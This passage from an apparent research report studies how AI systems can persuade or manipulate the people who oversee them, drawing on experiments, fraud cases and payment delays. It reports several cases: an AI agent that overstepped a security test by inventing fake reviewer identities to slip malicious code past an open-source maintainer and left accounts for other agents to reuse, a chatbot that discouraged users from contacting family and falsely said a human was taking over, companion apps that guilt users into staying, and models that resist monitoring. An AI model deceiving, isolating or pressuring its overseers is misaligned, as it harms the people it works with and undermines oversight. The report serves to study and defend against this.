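*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) helps to separate the effect of concealment from the effect of the amount of argument. A chatbot promoted sponsored products to shoppers, and about 61% chose one when the chatbot could sell freely. Labelling the products and warning people beforehand lowered this only to 55.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Telling the chatbot to hide its intentions lowered it to 40.7%, evidently because a chatbot has to give up some of its sales pitch to hide that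 it is selling.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to persuade them without revealing that goal. The chatbot stayed the same, but what participants were told about it varied. Without a notice, support rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent "AI-generated" label made no real difference, as nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. A notice that also quoted the chatbot's instructions cut the increase to 6.3 points.

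Together, these results suggest that a persuader benefits when the target doesn't know its purpose, but has to hold back to keep that purpose hidden. They also suggest that a company's general reminder that an agent is an AI is nearly useless, while a specific warning may halve the agent's influence.

A company can only quote instructions it knows about. If an agent has picked up a goal that nobody gave it, the notice would describe the wrong goal and might reassure the engineer. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that a warning may lose its effect once people have seen it many times, and an engineer would see this one many times.

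Noticing persuasion is not always enough to resist it. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), a chatbot steered people towards a particular book, and 36% changed their choice. Nearly 40% failed to guess that it was steering them, but the steering also worked on people who did guess.

### Consultants who questioned GPT-4

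None of these participants had the job of checking an AI's work. The participants closest to overseers were 72 Boston Consulting Group employees in a study that Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The consultants used GPT-4, a model from 2023, to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 of their prompts and classified the model's replies to questions and objections.

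GPT-4 usually defended its answer, and did so harder the more a consultant pushed. It began by adding statistics that supported its original conclusion. If the consultant persisted, it apologised, flattered them and promised to be transparent, but didn't change the conclusion. When questioned further, it used a wider mix of appeals to its own credibility, to logic and to the working relationship. In one reply, it apologised for the confusion and then blamed the consultant for not providing any financial data.

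Nobody had told GPT-4 to persuade anyone, and some of its behavior may have been ordinary helpfulness, since a person who asks for a justification should expect to get one. The study shows how a model can respond when people check its answers, but Walsh gives no figure for how many consultants accepted a wrong answer after an exchange like this. Newer models may respond differently, and the more recent experiments have used members of the public instead of professional reviewers.

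Still, the study exposes a weakness in a natural form of oversight. An engineer who doubts an agent's request may ask the agent about it, but the agent's answer is not an independent check. The researchers recommend checking facts outside the chat, which fits the evidence on hijacked phones in South Korea. They also recommend separate AI "judges" to criticise the first model's output, though these, like any second reviewer, would need their own source of facts.

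People who do not argue with an AI may be no safer from its persuasion. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. Every reply came from an AI, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued less, apparently because they saw no point in trying to change its mind, and it persuaded them more. The finding is not settled, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite another experiment in which it made little difference whether participants believed they were talking to a person or an AI. In any case, an engineer can refuse what an AI asks without winning the argument.

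### Google DeepMind's experiments

Akbulut and colleagues compared an AI persuader with a set of cards containing one-sided arguments. In the financial experiments, participants divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Among people who had initially favoured the fund that was not being promoted, 35% switched after reading the cards. When the model had a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate, 62% switched, and when it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, 65% did.

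The tactics seem to have done little to make the model more persuasive. In the conversations about public policy, the instructions more than tripled the share of replies with a manipulative cue, to 30.3%, but the two versions of the model changed people's minds about equally often. A company that scans its agent's messages for threats and flattery could therefore miss equally effective persuasion that uses neither.

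The subject mattered more. In conversations about food supplements, the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that a test in one field does not predict results in another, so these percentages may not apply to software approvals.

Google DeepMind has also argued, in a published safety case, that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacked the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers object that the safety case does not define severe harm.

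The outside reviewers also disputed the company's premise that an AI would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to do severe damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Neither involved concealment, and in each case one change that passed through the normal process was enough to cause the damage. For an overseer who can approve such changes, the chance of a single bad approval matters more than the average effect of persuasion.

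### Few tests of invented deadlines or discouraged advice

These experiments show that AI can persuade people, but they provide very little evidence on isolation and manufactured urgency. None randomly assigned people to an AI that invented a deadline while holding everything else constant, and none tested an AI that specifically discouraged people from seeking outside advice.

*When LLMs Manipulate* (Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing urgency. It showed 120 people a mixture of neutral and manipulative AI replies, some of which used "emotional urgency". These replies scored 0.53 on an index of vulnerability, compared with 0.22 for the neutral ones. But "emotional urgency" covered scarcity and fear as well as time pressure, so it is unknown how much of the effect came from time pressure. The index also combines compliance, trust and emotional reactions, so a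 reply could have raised the score by alarming people without changing any of their decisions.

Urgency can also make people suspicious. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), a study of phishing emails written by AI, 52.4% of the readers' comments that judged an email's urgency were favourable and 47.6% were unfavourable. One reader found a 48-hour deadline convincing, while another asked why the matter had to be urgent. These comments do not show what the readers would have done under real pressure.

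The most relevant figures on outside advice come from Akbulut and colleagues' financial experiments, which ended by offering participants a talk with a professional adviser. About 19% of the people who had talked to the model accepted, as did 17% of those who had read the cards. The difference was not significant, so the model evidently did not put people off advisers. However, the adviser was to help them apply the plan they had just made, and the researchers counted acceptance as a sign of commitment to it. Similarly, an engineer could ask a colleague to help carry out an agent's plan without asking whether the plan is sound.

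The missing experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers could give professional reviewers a series of requests from an AI agent, some of them harmful, and make a knowledgeable colleague available by message. They would randomly assign the reviewers to four groups. The agent would invent a deadline for the first group, give the second a reason not to involve the colleague, use both tactics on the third, and use neither on the fourth. Comparing the groups would show how often each tactic led reviewers to approve harmful requests, and whether using both increased those approvals by more than the sum of their separate effects.

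## What AI systems have done in use and in testing

An AI agent has invented colleagues to win over a real reviewer. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was measuring how well agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge when some of them went outside the challenge and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

### A maintainer and the agent's invented colleagues

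AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took 19 unauthorised actions across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The other five models took none in their combined 44 runs. These counts are a poor guide to how often another agent would do the same, because one Mythos 5 agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort.

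That agent tried to get a public open-source project to accept a change containing malicious code. Anyone can propose changes to such a project, but a maintainer decides which to accept. The maintainer was therefore overseeing the agent's action, despite never having agreed to supervise an AI.

The agent researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities. One fake account said it had reviewed the code and found no malware, and another thanked the first for the "independent" review, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. The agent also wrote in Danish to a maintainer who spoke it.

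The episode lasted 34.5 hours. The agent faked the independent approval only after a real person had flagged the change. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, which summarises AISI's technical report, adds that the agent called the malicious code an accidental leftover from development and used a second identity to present that excuse as verified. The fake police officers in the Social Security scam likewise arrived once the target had begun to push back.

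AISI writes that the agent used its fake identities to pressure the maintainer, which is false corroboration. Its incident report mentions no invented deadline and no attempt to keep the maintainer away from other people. Isolation would have been hard anyway, since strangers could see the proposed change and comment on it.

The maintainer refused the change. Somebody had already challenged it in public, so the agent couldn't deal with each doubter separately. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a sealed-off environment to see what it did without risking their own computer. These people succeeded because they examined the code itself, which more fake reviewers would not have changed. Similarly, an engineer who doubts an agent's request could try the change on a copy of the payment system before asking anyone's opinion.

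AISI does not treat the outcome as reassuring, saying that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI's staff did not notice it until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. The team then contained the incident within about an hour. The agent did not need to persuade AISI's staff of anything, because nobody was watching the tests as they ran.

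One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used these accounts. Checking whether an account has a history would give a reviewer little protection if the history came from an earlier agent. The shared accounts are also a reason not to count two AI agents as independent reviewers just because they ran separately.

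The conditions were unusual. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told the agents to leave real people alone. In some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, though agents also overstepped in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or how far the agent understood that the people were real. If the agent thought they were part of the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive a person, though the maintainer would still have received the same messages.

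Reviewers can also come under pressure after they refuse. The Decoder describes an earlier case in which an AI system ran a "smear campaign" against an open-source developer who had turned down AI-generated code, though a human was at least partly behind it. A company that wants its reviewers to be willing to say no should expect some of them to face retaliation, and should probably not leave them to answer the agent alone.

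### Lawsuits over ChatGPT and contact with family

The maintainer dealt with the agent for a day or two, but a group of American lawsuits concerns people who had talked to ChatGPT for months. Their families allege that it drew them away from others who might have helped.

Adam Raine, 16, died by suicide in April 2025, and Zane Shamblin, 23, in July. Both families sued OpenAI. The Shamblin complaint, filed in Los Angeles on 6 November 2025, alleges that ChatGPT caused Zane's mental illness and death after OpenAI upgraded it to GPT-4o, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025).

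The complaints quote the chat logs, which deserve more weight than the conclusions the families' lawyers draw from them. When Shamblin avoided contacting his mother on her birthday, ChatGPT wrote that he didn't owe anyone his presence just because of a date on a calendar. It told Raine that his brother had met only the version of him that Raine let him see, but that ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. When Raine wrote about leaving a sign that might lead someone to stop him, ChatGPT asked him not to and suggested making their conversation the first place where someone really saw him.

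In the logs from the night Shamblin died, ChatGPT also falsely told him that it was letting a human take over the conversation. When he asked whether it could really do that, it said it could not.

The families also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster dependence and that this contributed to the deaths. The quoted messages do not establish either claim. Lawyers selected them from very long records, and no log can show what would have happened if ChatGPT had answered differently. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, cautions that the motion to combine the cases is partisan, as such motions naturally are.

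OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. In its November 2025 answer to the family's lawsuit, the company said that the complaint quoted the chats selectively, and it gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. It also said that ChatGPT had urged Raine to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that he had broken the company's terms of use.

Both descriptions of the chats could be accurate, because a chatbot can recommend outside help a hundred times and still discourage it when someone is about to ask for it. Similarly, a company that counted how often its agent suggested consulting the security team would learn little unless it also looked at what the agent wrote when an engineer was about to consult them.

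At the end of January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that 13 cases be coordinated, including Raine's, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) also lists Shamblin's. By 1 December the group had grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would shield it from the stricter rules of product liability. Eight state attorneys general brought separate suits against the company on 14 October. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) compare these suits to the states' earlier claims against Meta. The families' account of what caused the deaths remains an allegation.

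These were young people in great distress, unlike an engineer approving database changes. The logs are still relevant because ChatGPT discouraged contact with others sympathetically. It offered understanding even when it asked Raine to leave no sign for others, which amounted to asking for secrecy. The Korean investment fraudster used much the same wording when he told a customer that he didn't owe the bank a detailed explanation, though the fraudster had a motive that nobody has shown ChatGPT to have had. An agent could kindly tell a tired engineer that there is no need to justify every decision to the security team.

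### Companion apps and goodbyes

Lawsuits concern the few cases that ended worst, so finding out how often chatbots try to keep users from leaving requires collecting replies systematically. Researchers did this in work published in 2025 on companion apps, which offer an AI friend or partner to talk to.

The researchers first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of real conversations, 11.5% to 23.2% contained a farewell, and the share passed half among some of the longest conversations. People who say goodbye tell the system exactly when they are about to leave.

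The researchers then had a language model play the user on six popular apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four pairs of messages with the companion, said goodbye and recorded the reply. On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies used some form of emotional manipulation. The most common kind suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer, hinted at something the user would miss, or described the companion physically holding the user back.

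| App | Manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for mental health and wellness. Its score of zero brings the overall rate down to 31% and shows that a companion app can let people leave. But these are percentages of scripted goodbyes after very short chats, so they don't show what share of real users get such a reply. They also don't show whether a company wrote the pleas into its instructions or the model learned them in training.

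To test whether the replies kept people in the chat, the researchers had 1,161 American adults talk with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a plain farewell or one of five manipulative ones, chosen at random. After the plain farewell, people stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages on average. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When it pleaded that it existed solely for them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

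Curiosity accounted for much of the extra engagement after the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to write more after all five kinds of message, perhaps to tell the companion off. Enjoyment did not explain why participants stayed. In another experiment, the same tactics made people feel manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

A minute and a half is much shorter than the hours that telephone fraudsters keep people on the line. But for an overseer, what happens when they try to leave the conversation may matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose the engineer writes, "I'll ask security and come back to you," and the agent answers that there is one thing about the outage the engineer should know first. The engineer has good reason to read on, and may then settle the question without asking anyone. Arguing about whether the agent should have said that would also keep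 the engineer in the conversation. A rule that automatically sends certain requests to a colleague would help, because the engineer could get a second opinion without having to leave.

### Disempowering patterns in 1.5 million conversations

Companion apps sell company, so their makers profit when people stay. General assistants have a wider range of uses. The largest study of how they affect people's judgement, Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025.

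The researchers looked for conversations that might lead users to form false beliefs, leave their moral judgements to Claude, or hand over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. One AI model filtered out conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a stronger one graded the rest from none to severe. The researchers described what they measured as "potential" for disempowerment, since a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

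Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. BOOM's *Anthropic Paper Flags ‘Disempowerment’ Risks in Real-World AI Chats* gives the rate for handing over decisions as one in 6,000. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of all conversations, and signs that a user had acted against their own values in 0.018%. Sharma and colleagues think these last two figures are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. They also calculate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 would have severe potential for false beliefs.

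In these conversations, Claude agreed with what users already suspected far more often than it made things up, which it seldom did. Such agreement is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell people what they want to hear. In some of the worst examples, users described being followed or targeted, Claude replied with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users built more elaborate theories on its replies.

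This kind of agreement can isolate someone. In conversations about relationships, after hearing only the user's side, Claude sometimes called a partner toxic or manipulative and told the user to leave or block them. An echo chamber's leader similarly makes outsiders seem untrustworthy, but in these conversations the user had usually asked for Claude's judgment.

Users also isolated themselves. Sharma and colleagues estimate that in about a quarter of the 3,850 conversations that showed moderate or severe dependence on Claude, the user's other sources of support were absent, estranged or rejected. Some users dismissed therapy or family as useless, and some avoided other people even though Claude recommended turning to them. People who talk to nobody else may have come to Claude for that reason, so their isolation is not evidence that Claude isolated them. DeLiema and colleagues' surveys of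 fraud victims had the same problem separating cause from effect with loneliness.

Software development made up about 40% of all conversations, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential of any kind, compared with about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. The low rate is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because the filter removed purely technical exchanges before the stronger model graded anything, and the grading concerned personal values more than technical matters such as permissions files. The study might well have missed a case in which Claude talked an engineer into a bad database change.

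In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users showed signs of having taken on false beliefs. Ratings fell below average only when users had acted against their own values, which they often said they regretted. Engineers' satisfaction with an agent is therefore a poor way to detect that it is misleading them, since those it has misled most may be the most satisfied.

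If users reward such replies, training on their ratings could make the replies more common. Sharma and colleagues tested this on one of the models that Anthropic uses to score replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and generated 32 replies to each. Selecting the replies that the model scored highest made disempowering answers neither much more nor much less common. This is evidence against this part of the training causing the problem, although it evidently wasn't removing the problem either.

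The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why. Claude may have changed, people may have become more willing to confide in it, or different people may have started leaving ratings. The grading is also limited because an AI model did it, it covered only one company's product, and it treated each conversation separately. For example, a person whom Claude influenced over thirty conversations would appear as thirty mild cases or not at all.

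### Models that expect a justification

A model can resist its overseers because its developers trained it to have principles and stand by them. Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) investigated this in *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* by training research models on three "constitutions", lists of principles that a model uses to criticise and rewrite its own answers. One constitution described a generally helpful and harmless assistant. Another, based on Aristotle's ethics, described a virtuous agent with dignity and projects of its own. The third described an agent that takes its goals from human authorities.

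Del Pinal and colleagues then used questions and simulated tasks to test how far each model would seek freedom from constant monitoring, try to gain resources or stand its ground, all of which they considered dangerous in a very powerful AI. Models showed more of this behavior the more virtue training they received. The subordinate models showed the least of it, but they were also the most willing to help with harmful requests, presumably because they deferred to whoever was asking.

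A model that expects overseers to justify themselves could cause trouble at an approval gate, the point where a system stops and waits for a person's consent. It might argue that an outage is hurting customers, that waiting is irresponsible and that this case deserves an exception. It could do this without inventing anything, and it would sound to the engineer in charge like a conscientious colleague making a reasonable case, which is harder to refuse than a threat.

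These were research models in situations that testers had built to put them under pressure, so the results don't show how often the agents companies use would behave this way. The categories are also open to dispute. One training question was whether the model would let a human overseer shut it down without justification. Wanting a reason is not obviously a vice, and a company might prefer an agent that objects to a bad order. This trade-off matters for oversight because an agent that never objects to an engineer's orders may also obey a fraudster who has taken over the engineer's account.

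### Intent, by-product and blame

An AI can do all of this without a plan against its overseers. If a company favours whatever keeps people talking, its companion chatbot may start pleading with users to stay when they say goodbye, even if nobody decided to isolate them. A model that learns from approval may confirm a user's suspicions about his family because he likes having them confirmed.

The AISI incident is less innocent, because the agent plainly set out to mislead the maintainer. AISI calls the deception a by-product, meaning that nobody had asked for it and it served the assigned task. According to The Decoder, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman suspects that models learn separate habits for separate kinds of work. If cybersecurity training rewarded only completing the task, a model that recognises a similar task may pursue it single-mindedly, without the caution it learned elsewhere.

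Experts disagree about how alarming this is. In Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," and argues that talk of AI going rogue obscures the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research company Apollo Research, takes it extremely seriously because several developers' agents have behaved this way even though the companies have a financial incentive worth billions of dollars to prevent it. Mitchell is right that AISI's choices made the incident possible, but AISI had asked the agent to solve a challenge and had not asked it to create fake colleagues. Most companies will also give their agents goals without listing every forbidden way to achieve them.

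Blame depends heavily on who intended or foresaw what. Lawyers for the families suing OpenAI allege that the company deliberately put emotional intimacy ahead of safety in its design decisions. Whether they can prove this matters a great deal, morally and perhaps legally. A company that knew its chatbot discouraged people from calling home would be more culpable than one that had no way of knowing.

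The maintainer did not need to know the agent's motive. The code was malicious whether the agent was scheming, over-eager or convinced that it was in a game, and reading the code was enough to justify refusing it. Similarly, an engineer who checks a reported outage on an instrument the agent cannot write to is protected equally against lies and honest mistakes. A company that required such checks only after proof of bad intent would leave itself exposed to sycophantic and over-eager agents, which are the kinds it is most likely to have.

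How much a company can trust a fix still depends on the agent's intent. If an agent hurries people only because its training rewarded speed, its developer can change the reward and test whether the agent still does it. An agent that was trying to weaken oversight might behave well during the test and resume afterwards. The test result would look the same in both cases, so a company should keep its second reviewers and waiting periods even after an agent passes.

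## Field evidence on mandatory delays

Banks and governments already make some people wait before they can send money, withdraw it or buy a gun. These holds stop an action until some time has passed or someone has reviewed it, whereas a cancellation right lets the action go ahead but gives the person a few days to undo it. A fraud victim who does nothing keeps the money during a hold but loses it if they only have a right to cancel.

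An AI company could likewise keep an agent's change out of the live payment system for a day, or apply it at once and give the engineer a day to reverse it.

### Holds that depend on suspicion

British banks normally have to complete a payment by the end of the next business day. Since 30 October 2024 they have been able to hold it for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone has deceived the customer, according to the FCA, a British financial regulator. The bank, not the customer, decides when the hold ends. It must establish its grounds by the end of the next business day and hold the payment no longer than necessary, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024).

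The government meant banks to use this time to contact the customer or relevant third parties. EMM Legal's *The New Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* quotes the minister responsible as saying this would help to "break the fraudster's spell before money is sent". There seems to be no published estimate of how much it has helped. An estimate would be hard to produce because a rule requiring British payment firms to reimburse fraud victims had taken effect three weeks earlier. That rule gave banks a strong financial reason to stop suspicious payments with or without the new power.

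Singapore went further with its Protection from Scams Act, in force since 1 July 2025. The police can order banks to restrict a person's transfers, cash withdrawals and credit, including transactions at a bank counter. The Star's *Tough love to protect scam victims* (2024) describes the intended targets as "stubborn" victims who insist they aren't being scammed. The Star's *Police can freeze bank accounts for scam protection* (2025) reports that the police consider, among other things, whether the person has already sent money and is still in contact with the scammer. An order lasts up to 30 days, and the police can extend it. The victim can apply for money to live on but can't lift the order.

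A restriction order would have suited the case of the Korean man whose bank twice lifted its restrictions when he phoned to ask. But the police treat an order as a last resort. They had issued only 12 by 15 February 2026 and had lifted one of those, the minister for home affairs told parliament (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Restriction orders issued under Protection from Scams Act 2025*, 2026).

Scam losses in Singapore fell from about S$1.1 billion in 2024 to S$913 million in 2025, according to The Star's *Singapore scam losses fall to S$913mil in 2025* (2026). If the 12 orders had caused the whole fall, each would have saved more than S$15 million, which is implausible. Losses fell by another 17.9% in the first half of 2026, and the Singapore Police Force's *Mid Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) credits many measures, including directives to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation.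 The Act may still have an effect beyond the orders issued, since some victims may give in to the police once they know officers could freeze their accounts.

Both laws apply only once somebody suspects fraud. A customer may never arouse suspicion if a fraudster has coached them to sound relaxed. Similarly, a company that delayed only suspicious requests from its AI agent would miss the most persuasive ones.

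### South Korea's automatic delays

South Korea relies more on delays that apply whether or not anyone suspects fraud. From June 2012, people had to wait ten minutes after a wired sum of 3 million won or more arrived before withdrawing it from a cash machine, according to ATM Marketplace's *S Korea makes a move to foil phishing scams* (2012). The delay was meant to give the authorities time to suspend a fraudster's account before the fraudster emptied it. The rule has since become stricter. Hana Bank's *Systems and Services for Preventing Voice Phishing* describes a 30-minute wait for sums of 1 million won (about $700) or more, which also covers transfers made at a machine but does not apply at bank counters.

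Hana Bank also offers an optional delay of at least three hours on a customer's own transfers. Customers can switch it on online but have to visit a branch to switch it off. A fraudster can easily guide someone through a menu by phone, but if the customer has to visit a branch, staff can hear the fraudster's story.

Other Korean delays cover actions that fraudsters often ask for. The Financial Services Commission's *Financial Measures to Stamp Out Vishing Scams* (2022) introduced a three-day block on transfers for people who had just remotely joined open banking, which lets a customer manage accounts at several banks through one app. Hyundai Card decided to hold larger cash advances for two hours if the customer had not taken one in the past year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Credit Card Companies on Alert to Prevent Voice Phishing*.

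The most informative figures come from three cryptocurrency exchanges that dropped their delays. Since 2019, Korean exchanges had voluntarily made customers wait before moving cryptocurrency to an outside wallet, with new users waiting 72 hours after a deposit. Bithumb, Coinone and Korbit ended the delay in the second half of 2024, saying it inconvenienced users. According to the Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb and Other Exchanges Resume Withdrawal Delay System*, the financial regulator found that fraud-related payment freezes then rose from an average of 13 a month to 402 at Bithumb and from 3 to 83 at Coinone. Korbit, which had had none before, recorded 29. All three exchanges agreed to bring the delay back.

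These are before-and-after figures, with no comparison group, from a regulator that wanted the delays restored. Telephone fraud was also growing across the country. But according to police, losses to callers posing as officials grew less than threefold between the first eight months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, while freezes at Bithumb grew about thirtyfold. The three exchanges also dropped their delays in different months (July, September and October), so a single unrelated event is an unlikely explanation.

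Much of this increase may be existing fraud that moved to Bithumb, since gangs sending stolen money through slower exchanges or by other means had a strong reason to switch. The figures are therefore good evidence that fraudsters avoid delays, but weak evidence of how much theft a delay prevents overall.

They also provide little evidence on whether waiting helps a victim think. The exchange's delay mainly gives banks and police time to freeze money that a victim has already been tricked out of. For AI oversight, this supports keeping an agent's action reversible while other people review it. It gives much weaker support for expecting an engineer to reconsider after waiting a day.

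### India's abandoned one-hour lag

In April 2026 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, proposed delaying some digital payments to counter manufactured urgency. Its discussion paper, *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds*, argued that fraudsters depend on urgency and continuous pressure, and that a short wait would break their psychological control. Transfers of ₹10,000 (a little over $100) or more to people and small firms would have taken an hour to go through.

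The ₹10,000 threshold was well chosen, because payments above it made up about 45% of reported fraud cases but 98.5% of the money lost. Smaller payments could therefore have stayed instant with little money left exposed to fraud.

The rest of the design was weaker. During the hour, the customer could cancel the payment, and the bank could ask for confirmation if it looked unusual. If the customer confirmed or did nothing, the money would go. This was close to a cancellation right, except that the bank had not yet sent the money. The customer could also skip the wait by marking a payment or recipient as trusted ("whitelisting"). The Reserve Bank of India acknowledged that fraudsters might persuade victims to do this.

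By November the Reserve Bank had reportedly dropped the lag. Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes 'Trusted Person' Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026) reports that the bank's new draft would let any customer choose a "trusted person" to approve transfers above a limit the customer sets. A transfer would lapse unless that person approved it within an hour, whereas under the lag it would have gone through if nobody responded. But the scheme is voluntary, and it excludes transfers through the Unified Payments Interface, India's widely used instant payment system. Most of the draft's rules would start only in July 2027, so there are no results yet.

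| Hold | Trigger | Length | Who can end or avoid it | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK payment delay | Bank suspects fraud | Up to 4 business days | Bank | No separate estimate |
| Singapore restriction order | Police think a person is likely to pay a scammer | Up to 30 days, extendable | Police | 12 orders by February 2026; savings unknown |
| South Korean cash machine delay | Incoming sum of 1 million won or more | 30 minutes | Customer, at a bank counter | No separate estimate |
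| South Korean cryptocurrency delay | New user's deposit | 72 hours | Exchange | Freezes rose sharply after three exchanges dropped it |
| Indian lag (proposed, then dropped) | Transfer of ₹10,000 or more | 1 hour | Customer | Never in force |

### Cooling-off rights

Cancellation rights are much older. Since the 1970s, a Federal Trade Commission rule has given Americans three business days to cancel most purchases of $25 or more from a salesperson who comes to their home. The seller has to tell the buyer about this right and provide a cancellation form. Legislators had in mind the pushy door-to-door salesman, who mildly isolates and hurries customers by catching them at home and wanting a signature before he leaves.

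In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), Jeff Sovern, a law professor at St. John's University, examined how much buyers use their right to cancel a purchase. Most of the sellers he surveyed said that few or none of their customers ever cancelled, and he called the protection "illusory".

Cancellation rates may also be low because most buyers were happy with what they bought, or because the rule made sellers less pushy. The figures are sellers' own estimates. Sovern's survey can't show the most important number, which is how many people regretted a purchase but kept it.

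Still, there are good reasons to expect a cancellation right to fail people who need it. They have to realise that something is wrong, remember the deadline and then tell the seller they have changed their minds. Lyla, in the Which? interviews, went several weeks without finding time to phone her sister. A buyer who has already paid may also prefer to think the purchase was sensible.

An engineer with a day to reverse an agent's change is in much the same position. By the next morning the change is in place, the agent has reported success and there are new requests to answer. If the change gave the agent more permissions, the agent may already have used them, and reversing the change would not undo what it did with them.

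### Handgun waiting periods

Handgun laws provide some of the best causal evidence on the effects of delay. Some American states make buyers wait, usually a few days, between paying for a handgun and receiving it. The wait is automatic, and buyers cannot waive it. It is meant partly to let anger or despair pass before they have a weapon.

In *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (2017), Michael Luca, Deepak Malhotra and Christopher Poliquin compared states that introduced or repealed a waiting period between 1970 and 2014 with states that made no change at the time. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%. They also reduced gun suicides by 7% to 11%, depending on which other differences between states the researchers controlled for.

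A state might introduce a waiting period because killings are rising, or as part of a wider campaign against crime, and either could distort the comparison. The researchers therefore also looked at the federal Brady Act, which in 1994 temporarily imposed a five-day wait on states that had not chosen one. Gun homicides also fell in those states relative to the others.

Other researchers disagree about homicide. Jens Ludwig and Philip Cook's 2000 study of the Brady Act found no detectable effect on homicide, though gun suicides fell among people aged 55 and over. *Looking Down the Barrel of a Loaded Gun*, by Griffin Edwards and colleagues (2018), also found no clear effect on homicide but estimated that delays cut gun suicides by 2% to 5%, and it detected no matching rise in suicides by other means. The evidence is therefore more consistent for suicide than for homicide, and a passing impulse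 probably also matters most in suicide.

A delay can save lives even when nobody contacts the buyer or offers new information, but nobody is pressuring the buyer during those days either. A suicidal crisis may pass by itself, whereas a fraudster can call every few hours during a three-day wait to keep the victim afraid. The young woman in Jeonbuk was ready to hand over 50 million won after four days alone in a motel.

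A delay should therefore work better against agitation, which can fade within an hour, than against a false belief, since the effects of AI persuasion can partly last for weeks. A night's sleep may be enough to calm an engineer whom an agent has frightened with talk of an outage. But if the agent has convinced the engineer that the security team misunderstands the system, the engineer will probably still think so in the morning.

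### How persuaders get round a delay

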